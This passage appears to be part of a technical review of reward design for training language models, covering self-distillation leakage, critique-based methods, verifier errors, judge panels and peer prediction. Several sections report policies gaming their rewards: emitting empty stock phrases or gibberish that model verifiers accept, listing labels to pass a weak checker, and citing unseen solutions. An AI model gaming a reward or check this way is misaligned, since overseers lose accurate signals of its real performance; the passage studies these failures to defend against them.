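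The 4,096-token limit on training attempts might itself have taught the models to be brief. To check, Kaur and colleagues trained the smallest model on scores from Qwen3-8B under the same limit. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when Qwen3-8B wasn't given the solution, but fell to 35.0% when it was. Giving Qwen3-8B the solution therefore did harm that the token limit can't explain. Whether the missing "waits" caused the loss is less certain, as Kaur and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't restore the words and measure accuracy again.

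Chen, Liu and colleagues come closer to such a test in *Steering the Teacher* (2026). They adjust the informed copy's internal activations so that it encourages reconsideration and refers less to the solution. The trained model reconsiders about as often as the original and is more accurate than one trained by plain self-distillation. The gain may not come from reconsideration alone, because the method also reduces references to the solution.

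### Information the policy can't reproduce

Leakage can also be explicit. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a trained model doubted its own calculation because "the reference solution says 'No'", although its prompt contained no reference solution. Such references became more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then declined.

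Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the policy can't tell whether an answer is A or B, and each is right half the time. An informed copy gives the right one a probability of 1 every time. The best an uninformed policy can do is to give each a probability of 0.5, which leaves a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. In general,

average divergence from the copy = divergence from the copy's average prediction + I

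where the average prediction is taken over the different solutions the copy might have seen. I is the mutual information between the next token and the solution, given the question and the attempt so far. It measures how much the solution helps to predict the token, and no change to the policy can reduce it.

The policy can lower its loss on a training question by memorising the solution. Yang and colleagues argue that updates on individual questions push it to do this once it has learned the more general lessons. Their theorem assumes that the solution is uncertain given the question. This is reasonable when there are many ways to solve a problem or the policy is too weak to solve it, but a stronger policy could work out the answer to a question like 17 × 24 and remove much of the loss without memorising.

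### Hints, solutions and final answers

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, August 2026), a review of self-distillation, proposes that extra information helps only if the policy could reconstruct it when in use. A plan or a hint about the next step may meet this condition, but a bare final answer doesn't. Besides the losses in reasoning models, the review collects two comparisons between kinds of information.

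The first comes from *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-1.7B on token scores from Qwen3-8B. Before training, the small model scored 60.4 on C-Eval, a Chinese examination benchmark. After training, it scored 59.5, slightly worse than before, when the extra information was the final answer, 63.0 with no extra information, and 71.3 with hints that broke the problem into steps without carrying them out.

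These scores aren't directly comparable with the 17% loss. Kaur and colleagues had reasoning models learn from informed copies of themselves. Yu and colleagues had a larger model teach a smaller one, with long reasoning turned off in both models. Providing the final answer also had different effects in the two settings. In self-distillation, it left accuracy close to its original level and did less harm than providing a full solution.

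Withholding the answer wasn't enough by itself in Yu and colleagues' experiments either. When they gave the hints only to the larger model, the small model improved faster at first, then declined. Their full method also gives the hints to a copy of the small model and compares its predictions with the larger model's. If the larger model is still much more confident in a token, the difference probably reflects ability, and the small model learns strongly from that token. If the predictions are similar, most of the larger model's advantage over the small model without hints comes from the hints, and training gives the token less weight. The score of 71.3 therefore reflects this weighting as well as the hints.

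The second comparison, by Kara and Ersoy, used self-distillation throughout. A critic model copied the correct steps of the policy's attempt word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training with these critiques scored 5.27 points higher than training with reference solutions and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. A reference solution changed the informed copy's predictions everywhere, even where the policy was already right, while the critique changed them only at the faulty steps.

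By this description, a critique of the multiplication would read "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408", which includes the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence for correcting only what is wrong than for withholding the answer.

### MulFeRL: critiques when every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a question on which every attempt fails, and MulFeRL uses critiques only in this case. For each question, training runs as follows:

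1. The policy makes eight attempts without a critique, and a verifier checks them. If some pass and some fail, the program applies GRPO as usual. If all pass, it moves on.
2. If all fail, GPT-4o reads the attempts and writes a short critique. It must quote the line where the reasoning first goes wrong and suggest how to fix it, but its instructions forbid it to reveal the final answer or give a full solution.
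3. The program places the critique in a fixed slot at the start of the policy's reasoning, and the policy makes eight new attempts.
4. If only some of these pass, the program applies GRPO to them. If all pass, it compares them with the earlier failures. If all fail, it requests another critique. After two unsuccessful rounds it drops the question without updating the policy.

A modest improvement in the policy's chance of passing can make a large difference over several attempts. If a critique raises each attempt's chance from 2% to 20%, the chance that at least one of eight passes rises from 15% to 83%.

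When all the new attempts pass, GRPO again has no contrast to learn from. MulFeRL pairs each success y⁺ with a random failure y⁻ from the previous round and minimises

−log σ(τ[s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) − γ])

where s is the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and under a fixed reference model, divided by its length. The constants τ and γ set the scale and the required margin. As in DPO, this raises the probability of the success relative to the failure. Each probability is conditional on the prompt that produced the response, including any critique, but the policy doesn't train to write the critique itself.

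Feedback must not reveal the answer because the verifier can't distinguish a calculated 408 from a copied one. If GPT-4o supplied the number, all eight attempts might pass, and training would reinforce copying. The rule only reduces this risk, since a detailed list of corrections can still leave the policy with little to work out.

Li and colleagues compared MulFeRL with methods that use the other routes. The table gives each method's average accuracy on the eight benchmarks when tested without outside critiques.

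| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 33.6% | 53.1% |
| Self-distillation from critiques | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| GRPO, no critiques | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8% | 63.7% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

MulFeRL also takes more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning because it generates extra attempts. Removing these attempts lowered Qwen3-4B's score to 61.3%, about the same as with GRPO. Removing only the comparison of successes with earlier failures left the score at 66.0%.

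None of these comparisons isolates the effect of withholding the answer. The closest is with a version in which the policy imitated GPT-4o's own outputs, with about the same GPT-4o usage. It reached 44.1% and 66.2%, both roughly two points below MulFeRL. Learning from a stronger model's answers can therefore give most of the same benefit, at least on these benchmarks.

### Self-Distilled RLVR: the verifier sets the direction

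Yang and colleagues allow the informed copy to see the final answer but limit what it can do with it. The verifier decides whether an attempt's tokens become more or less probable, and the copy only adjusts the size of each token's update. For each token, the program calculates

Δ = log(probability under the informed copy / probability under the policy)

The token's weight w is e^Δ if the attempt has a positive advantage and e^(−Δ) if it has a negative one. Its final advantage is

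A · [(1 − λ) + λ · clip(w, 0.8, 1.2)]

where A is the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage, and clip limits w to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Since the expression in square brackets is always positive, the copy can't reverse the verifier's decision.

In the earlier example, the policy gave "Wait" a probability of 20% and the informed copy gave it 2%. If the attempt succeeds, w is 0.1, and the clip raises it to 0.8. With λ at its starting value of 0.5, "Wait" gets 90% of the attempt's advantage. This method still reinforces the token, though slightly less than the rest of the attempt, whereas self-distillation would have made it less likely.

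A weaker form of the bias remains. In a failed attempt, the same word gets 110% of the usual penalty, so the method rewards hesitation slightly less than usual when the policy is right and penalizes it slightly more when the policy is wrong. This effect is temporary because λ falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 training steps, after which the method is ordinary GRPO.

On five benchmarks of reasoning about images, the starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 51.5%. GRPO raised this to 53.9%, self-distillation to 52.5%, and Self-Distilled RLVR to 56.2%. Adding the GRPO and self-distillation losses together gave only 52.9%, so the way they are combined matters. Self-Distilled RLVR's 2.3-point gain over GRPO is surprisingly large for an adjustment of at most 10% per token, and it comes from only one model. The self-distillation run also used full solutions and a learning rate ten times as high,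 so comparing it with Self-Distilled RLVR doesn't isolate the effect of giving the verifier control over direction.

The design does not protect against a wrong answer key. The verifier would reward the wrong answer, and the informed copy would give extra weight to the tokens that support it.

### When leakage does little harm

The benefits of detailed feedback can outweigh the harm from leakage. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the self-distilled model scored a point higher than before training, even though self-distillation had taught it to cite solutions it couldn't see. Its accuracy peaked early, so stopping training near the peak may preserve more of the gain.

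Kaur and colleagues also found small improvements in two instruction-tuned models, which don't write long chains of thought. When they trained Qwen3-4B with reasoning off and tested it with reasoning on, it kept its original accuracy. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), by some of the same researchers, reports the same contrast, with losses of 8 to 11 points when reasoning was on during training.

The first paper on self-distillation with reference solutions, by Zhao and colleagues, reported large gains. According to Robert and Qader, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 36.7% to 43.9% on a 2025 mathematics competition, whereas Kaur and colleagues saw the same model fall from 39.8% to 30.2% on that competition. Zhao and colleagues limited training attempts to 1,024 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. Later versions of Zhao and colleagues' method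 turn off the feedback on words of deliberation to keep training stable, which suggests that they ran into the same difficulty.

A model's average accuracy can also rise even as it becomes less likely to solve some problems. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but less likely to find unusual solutions to the others.

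### Mistaken diagnoses

When feedback withholds the answer, the policy can't copy it, but the critic's diagnosis can still be wrong. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with critics of different strengths. GRPO without a critic reached 61.2%.

| Critic | Self-distillation | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 60.1% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
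| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

With the weakest critic, self-distillation and Critique-GRPO did about three points worse than training without critiques. MulFeRL did no worse than GRPO, probably because it uses critiques only when every attempt has failed and updates the policy only when a new attempt passes the verifier. A bad critique therefore mostly wastes computation. Weak critics' critiques may be vague as well as mistaken, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from the mistakes.

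Bad critiques could still mislead the policy after MulFeRL training. When Li and colleagues gave it critiques with reversed verdicts, its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.2%. The method's protection during training depends on having a verifier, which most essays and medical conversations lack. If a critic wrongly objects to sound medical advice, the policy may replace it with something worse, and a judge with the same misconception would give the revision a higher reward.

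## Checking outcomes with verifiers

A script that compares the final answer with 408 gives the same reward to a curt response and a flattering one, as long as both reach 408. It ignores everything except the answer, so length, tone and agreement with the user can't raise the reward by themselves. With a pass-or-fail reward, the reward gap of a trait is

Δ = P(pass | trait) − P(pass | no trait)

If the verifier makes no mistakes, a trait's reward gap is the difference in accuracy between responses with the trait and responses without it. Suppose users often suggest wrong answers, so that responses agreeing with the user are right 30% of the time and other responses are right 50% of the time. Agreement then has a reward gap of −0.2, and training makes it less common, even if raters would have liked it.

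A trait can still spread if it usually accompanies correct answers, as happened with the habit of following hints in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Real verifiers also make mistakes, which vary with what they check.

### Answer matching

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. It may compare them as text, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebraic expressions. Such a checker rarely accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a right one written in an unexpected way.

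*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how often checkers reject correct answers. It rewrote nearly 5,000 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so every rejection was an error and nobody had to judge it. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. With the library's default settings, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation.

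Xin also found a false positive in a checker that allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Xin didn't train a policy with this checker. The tolerance that made accuracy plateau in Egashira and colleagues' experiment was a thousand times as wide.

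Rewrites don't show how often policies write answers in these forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on models' own responses to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers passed were right, but the checkers passed only 86% of the right answers on average, 78% on a harder dataset and less than 60% on general science questions. They also missed more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

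*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that a widely used checker had marked wrong. Two language models both judged 38.5% of them correct. This is a share of the rejected responses, not a false negative rate. The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the answer, followed by formatting and notation.

These rejections waste training data. Early in a GRPO run, the checker rejected all eight responses to about half of the prompts, while the language models rejected all eight for only 35%. On the difference, about 15% of prompts, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it. More computation may not make up for such errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added false positives and false negatives to the rewards for school mathematics problems, and the resulting gap in accuracy persisted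 even with much more computation.

### Unit tests

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It doesn't check other inputs, so it tends to accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which an automated attacker found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests can also reject correct programs. When language models wrote replacement tests for such tasks, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct repair.

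Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how weak tests affect training and registered the main analysis in advance. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 tests for each of the same problems. Zhang trained one group of models with the MBPP tests as the reward and another with the MBPP+ tests. Both groups started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds each.

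The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. But when Zhang scored both groups of models on new problems with extra tests, the models trained with the original tests were only 0.20 points behind. The upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set beforehand. Both groups had improved on the starting model by about two points, so the small difference isn't due to both runs failing.

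Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected. About 48% were wrong, but many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs. So the weak tests rewarded wrong code, but the share of such rewards didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs.

This is probably because the mistakes that a weak suite accepts differ from problem to problem. A program that mishandles empty lists may pass on one task and fail on the next, so the policy can't learn a trick that works across tasks. Also, when correct and incorrect programs both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour either. The result held in two other model families, but all the models were small, and a larger one might find shortcuts that these didn't.

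A checker with the same gap on every task is more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark by Helff and colleagues in which a model must infer a rule from labelled examples. The checker tests only whether the answer gives the right labels. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of stating a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

Developers can find many of the weak test suites before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and calculated the share of passing programs that failed the extra tests. This share predicted the problems on which training would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst suites removes about half of the false positives.

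### Formal proofs

In a proof language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Unlike answer matching or unit tests, it therefore checks the reasoning as well as the result. But it checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author had in mind.

Suppose someone writes a theorem about all real numbers x with x² < 0. No such numbers exist, so any conclusion about them can be proved, even one that looks false. Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. Its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement that looks right on paper may mean something else in Lean.

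Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five collections of Lean problems, although the auditors had mechanical proof for only 398 of them. Some statements were vacuous, like the one about x² < 0, so a model could earn reward without solving a real problem. Others were impossible to prove, so even a perfect policy would fail them.

### Model-based verifiers

When answers are too varied for rules, developers use language models to compare responses with a reference, because a model can recognise that "180 minutes" and "3 hours" are the same answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using a model instead of a rule made little difference when policies trained on mostly numerical answers, but had a large benefit when the answers were complex mathematical objects.

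The same flexibility leads to mistakes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples in which a strict script rejected f(x) = 2x because it was in a box, while OpenAI's o3 gave credit for sets that were only partly right.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared a rule and a model as verifiers on the MATH-500 benchmark. The first two rows of the table give the verifiers' error rates, as Gupta and Joshi report them, and the other rows are calculated from those rates. J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and it determines the speed of learning when errors are random.

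| | Rule | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Wrong answers passed | 0% | 33.6% |
| J | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Rewards that go to wrong answers, if half of all answers are right | 0% | 29% |
| Rewards that go to wrong answers, if a tenth are right | 0% | 78% |

The model did worse than the rule on both kinds of error. The last row matters most for training on hard problems, where a policy fails most of the time at first. With this model as the verifier, nearly four in five rewards would go to wrong answers. The rule would lose much of its advantage on general science questions, because rules miss more than 40% of right answers there.

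Model-based verifiers can also err towards rejecting right answers. In El Mansouri and colleagues' tests, one reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude from such cases that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a rule or a model.

### Rewards for empty answers

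A model's false positives are also easier to exploit than a rule's rejections. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when one of their training runs collapsed. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the question, the reference answer and the policy's response. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the verifier kept passing them even though most were only a stock phrase introducing a solution, with no solution after it.

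Ordinary solutions often start with such a phrase, so the policy probably only had to learn to stop there. Zhao and colleagues tried ten empty responses on other models and found that nearly all of the models had the same weakness. According to Gupta and Joshi's figures, Llama 3 70B accepted the empty responses 81% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 67% and GPT-4o 15%.

Zhao and colleagues fixed the fault by training new verifiers on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 responses that were cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. The new verifiers accepted almost none of the empty responses and agreed with human verdicts as closely as before. But the researchers didn't train a policy against the new verifiers, and doing so might expose other weaknesses.

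Ordinary accuracy training can make a verifier easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier to recognise more correct answers. The share it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But when they used it to train a policy, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's scores for the same responses fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of gibberish. This did not happen with the original, less accurate verifier.

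Both of these verifiers wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. A third, which gave only a verdict, was much harder to fool, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading response can steer a verifier's written reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with judges, by contrast, policies scored well only when trained with judges that reasoned. Reasoning may have helped those judges more because they had to assess open-ended writing, while a verifier with a reference answer only has to compare two answers.

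### A rule first, then a model

Since rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, a developer can trust the answers a rule accepts and have a model recheck only those it rejects. Huang and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and Xu and colleagues used TinyV, a small verifier built for the task. Cai and colleagues rechecked only about a tenth of the rejections, used the results to estimate the rule's false negative rate, and reweighted the training updates to compensate. The table shows the gains in average benchmark scores, and some of its figures come from Gupta and Joshi. The gains aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and benchmarks.

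| Design | Gain over the rule alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| TinyV | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step |
| Cai and colleagues | 1.2 to 2.8 points | Rechecking about 10% of rejections |

The danger in this design is that every wrong answer the rule rejects gets a second chance. The combined false positive rate is

FP = FP_rule + (1 − FP_rule) · FP_model

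where FP_model is the share of the rejected wrong answers that the model passes. With the MATH-500 figures this is 33.6%, the same as for the model alone. Even if the model recovered every right answer that the rule had missed, J would be only 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the rule by itself. Rechecking therefore helps only if the model rarely passes wrong answers. In Huang and colleagues' ordinary tests, more than 98% of the answers that their combination passed were right.

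The rule doesn't protect against exploitation either. Huang and colleagues used their fine-tuned verifier in the same arrangement, and the gibberish failed the rule, so it went on to the model, which accepted it. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported TinyV's own false positive rate.

A developer can also use the two verifiers for different purposes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* bases the reward on the rule's result and uses a model's graded scores for finer feedback on harder cases, such as partly correct answers.

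A verifier that is more accurate in ordinary tests may improve the trained policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi cite a trained verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the resulting policy by only 0.8 points. They also warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and only seven test a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning.

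### Occasional checks on self-training

When a policy is trained on labels from its own majority vote, a shared mistake can reinforce itself. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. Outside checks can prevent this even when they are few or unreliable.

In one study, labeling 20% of the problems was enough to prevent a collapse, but only when the researchers targeted which problems to label instead of picking them at random. Another study rewarded the majority answer only if a program could translate it into a Lean statement and prove it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when it was trained with the true answers as labels.

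A third study used a tool whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving approved responses more weight in a majority vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Suppose that of 16 responses, five give the right answer, six share a wrong answer, and five each give a different wrong answer. The tool approves four of the right responses, two of the six that share a wrong answer, and all of the other five, so 36% of its approvals are correct. If approved responses count double, the right answer beats the shared wrong one by nine votes to eight, instead of losing by six to five. Discarding all unapproved responses did worse than weighting, presumably because it also discards right answers.

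Egashira and colleagues' alternation with a perfect verifier follows the same idea of spending a better check on only part of the training.

### Auditing what the verifier accepts

Rechecking rejected responses can't reveal a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record can't reveal it either. Two versions of a task can have the same verifier even if every accepted response is right in one version and some are wrong in the other. The policy gets the same rewards in both, so training produces the same responses, updates and logs. An alarm based on these logs must therefore go off in both versions or in neither.

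Any correction that uses only the verifier is limited for the same reason. The verifier may accept two responses, where only the first is right in one version of the task and only the second is right in the other. An update that suppresses the wrong response in one version would then suppress the right response in the other. A KL penalty has the same limit, because it depends only on the policy and not on which responses are right. Other knowledge of the task can help, since it may rule out one of the versions.

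Training can increase the reward from a verifier while reducing accuracy. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 90% and q rises from 20% to 50%, the reward goes up by half, but accuracy falls from 48% to 45%.

An audit supplies the missing information by establishing whether an accepted response is really right. Moya and colleagues use audits to add a correction to each update:

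update = g − λ · (h − (g·h / g·g) · g)

Here g is the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, h is the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting h alone could also suppress right answers that resemble the errors. The term in brackets removes the part of h along g, so the correction does not immediately change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Any probability it takes from accepted errors then goes to right answers.

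They tested this on a small language model that had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. The model first trained on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and plain failures. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were right. With audits of every accepted response, 97.2% were right, and with audits of a random quarter, 95.2% were right.

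The partial audits work because responses are selected at random. If each accepted response has a one-in-four chance of an audit, the program gives each error it finds four times the weight, so the correction points in the right direction on average. With rarer audits, the estimate is noisier and a single correction may point the wrong way. If auditors never check some kind of response, the method has no guarantee for errors of that kind. The audits must also continue as the policy changes, and wrong audit labels weaken the correction.

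The experiment used a simple task on which a program could determine every true answer. Where no program can do that, auditing a quarter of the responses that pass is a lot of work. Xu and colleagues' runs generated 1,024 responses per batch, so if half passed, someone would have to audit 128 per batch. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer, but answer checkers make that error most often. A developer whose verifier both accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones would need to audit some rejections as well.

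### What outcome checks leave out

An answer checker rewards a right answer even if the reasoning is bad, as when two errors cancelled out in the earlier sum of primes. On a hard problem, such a response may be the only correct one in its group, and GRPO then strongly reinforces every faulty step. Some developers use a model to grade each step instead, but this brings back the biases of a judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 43% of a policy's gain in this kind of reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses, which means that much of the gain had come from the wording.

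Formal proof avoids faulty steps, but most questions aren't written in Lean and have to be translated. When the program translated majority answers into Lean and proved them, 84.5% of the answers it approved were correct. The proofs of the other answers could be valid but prove a statement that doesn't match the question.

Developers often leave out questions whose answers are hard to check, which also biases training. Xu and colleagues found that policies trained on easily checked answers did poorly on these questions. A model may therefore improve on problems with numerical answers while learning less about those that need a written answer.

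Verifiers can't check many of the qualities that people want in a response. A program can't test whether a reply to a grieving user was kind, and the effect of advice about a quarrel may not be known for months. For these qualities, developers still have to base the reward on a person's or a model's opinion.

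## Choosing and equipping the evaluator

When the reward has to be an evaluator's opinion, the developer still chooses the evaluator, when to ask for the opinion, and what the evaluator can consult first. Each choice can remove some errors before training can amplify them.

### Raters who didn't write the prompt

Users often rate the answers to their own questions. A user who believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon brings that mistake to both the question and the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this "author-coupled" labelling makes rewards and policies more sycophantic than labelling by other people does.

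A rater may prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because the rater shares the user's belief. A separate rater is less likely to share the belief but may still want to be kind.

Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the answer that agrees with it 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 35% of the time. If the raters are users who all hold the misconception, the reward gap in favour of the agreeing answer is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the raters are independent and 30% of them hold it, the agreeing answer wins 45.5% of the time. The gap is then about −0.18, and weak optimisation makes agreement rarer. But if 80% of the independent raters hold it, the gap is 0.53. Using independent raters should therefore help most with rare misconceptions and least with common ones.

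Chatbot Arena's voters rated answers to their own questions and strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, which fits the conjecture. But this is at most weak evidence, because the datasets with other kinds of rater differed in many other ways. A better test would have users and strangers rate the same answers. Strangers also have a disadvantage as raters, since they may not know what the user needed.

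### Judges from other model families

A developer can similarly separate an AI judge from the policy by choosing a judge from another model family. This should reduce preference leakage, but it does much less to stop the judge from making the same factual mistakes as other models, which matters when a developer combines several judges.

Suppose three judges each err 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

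3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three judges each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote errs about 10% of the time. If they always err on the same questions, the majority still errs 20% of the time, so the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses is the better explanation. For these three datasets, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. In RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot responses.

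Kohli converted the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On MNLI, φ was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Expected if judges were independent |
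|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.3 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel of nine every time, but a developer needs questions with known answers to find out which judge is best. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike, and weighting their votes by accuracy hardly helped.

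Choosing one judge per family didn't make the judges' errors independent either. Two models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than two from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to four to six independent votes.

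*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap among ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Treating their votes as independent made small differences look conclusive. In samples of 100 response pairs, a test that counted every vote separately gave a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

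A panel can still dilute a quirk that only one judge has. If one judge in nine adds 0.9 to the score of any response with a heading, the panel's average rises by only 0.1, but if all nine do it, the average rises by 0.9 and the policy can exploit the quirk as easily as it could with a single judge. The methods for combining judges that Gupta and Joshi review have not been tried in reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much this dilution would reduce bias in a trained policy.

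### Rewarding raters without knowing the answer

If raters agree for bad reasons, paying them to agree makes the problem worse. *Peer prediction* is a family of methods for rewarding truthful judgments when nobody knows the right answer. One simple version compares two raters' verdicts and pays the first rater

P(same verdict on the same response) − P(same verdict on different responses)

A rater who approves everything earns nothing, because their rate of agreement with another rater is the same on shared responses as on unrelated ones. Suppose half the responses are good and two honest raters are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 68% of shared responses and would agree on 50% of unrelated ones, so each earns the difference, 0.18.

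Shared error is again the weakness. If both raters approve exactly the responses that are longer than average, they always agree when rating the same response and agree half the time when rating different ones. Each then earns 0.5, far more than they would by rating honestly.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned to deceive, rewarding it according to how well its answers helped to predict other models' answers. The training restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even when a tiny language model calculated the reward. A misconception that all the models share would be much harder to remove this way, because it would not stand out as a deceptive model does among honest ones.

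### Feedback after the consequences

Neither an independent rater nor a panel can know how a piece of advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, postpone the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.) Their main experiment trains a shopping assistant:

1. A simulated shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the shopper has to ask about them.
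2. The shopper talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
3. A language model acting as a *world model* supplies the outcome, for example that the television doesn't have 8K resolution.
4. The shopper compares this experience with another one and picks the better service. Training then uses these choices as ordinary preference data.

For comparison, the researchers trained other models on ratings given before step 3. Llama 3.1 70B played both the shopper and the world model, and the chatbots were much smaller Llama models.

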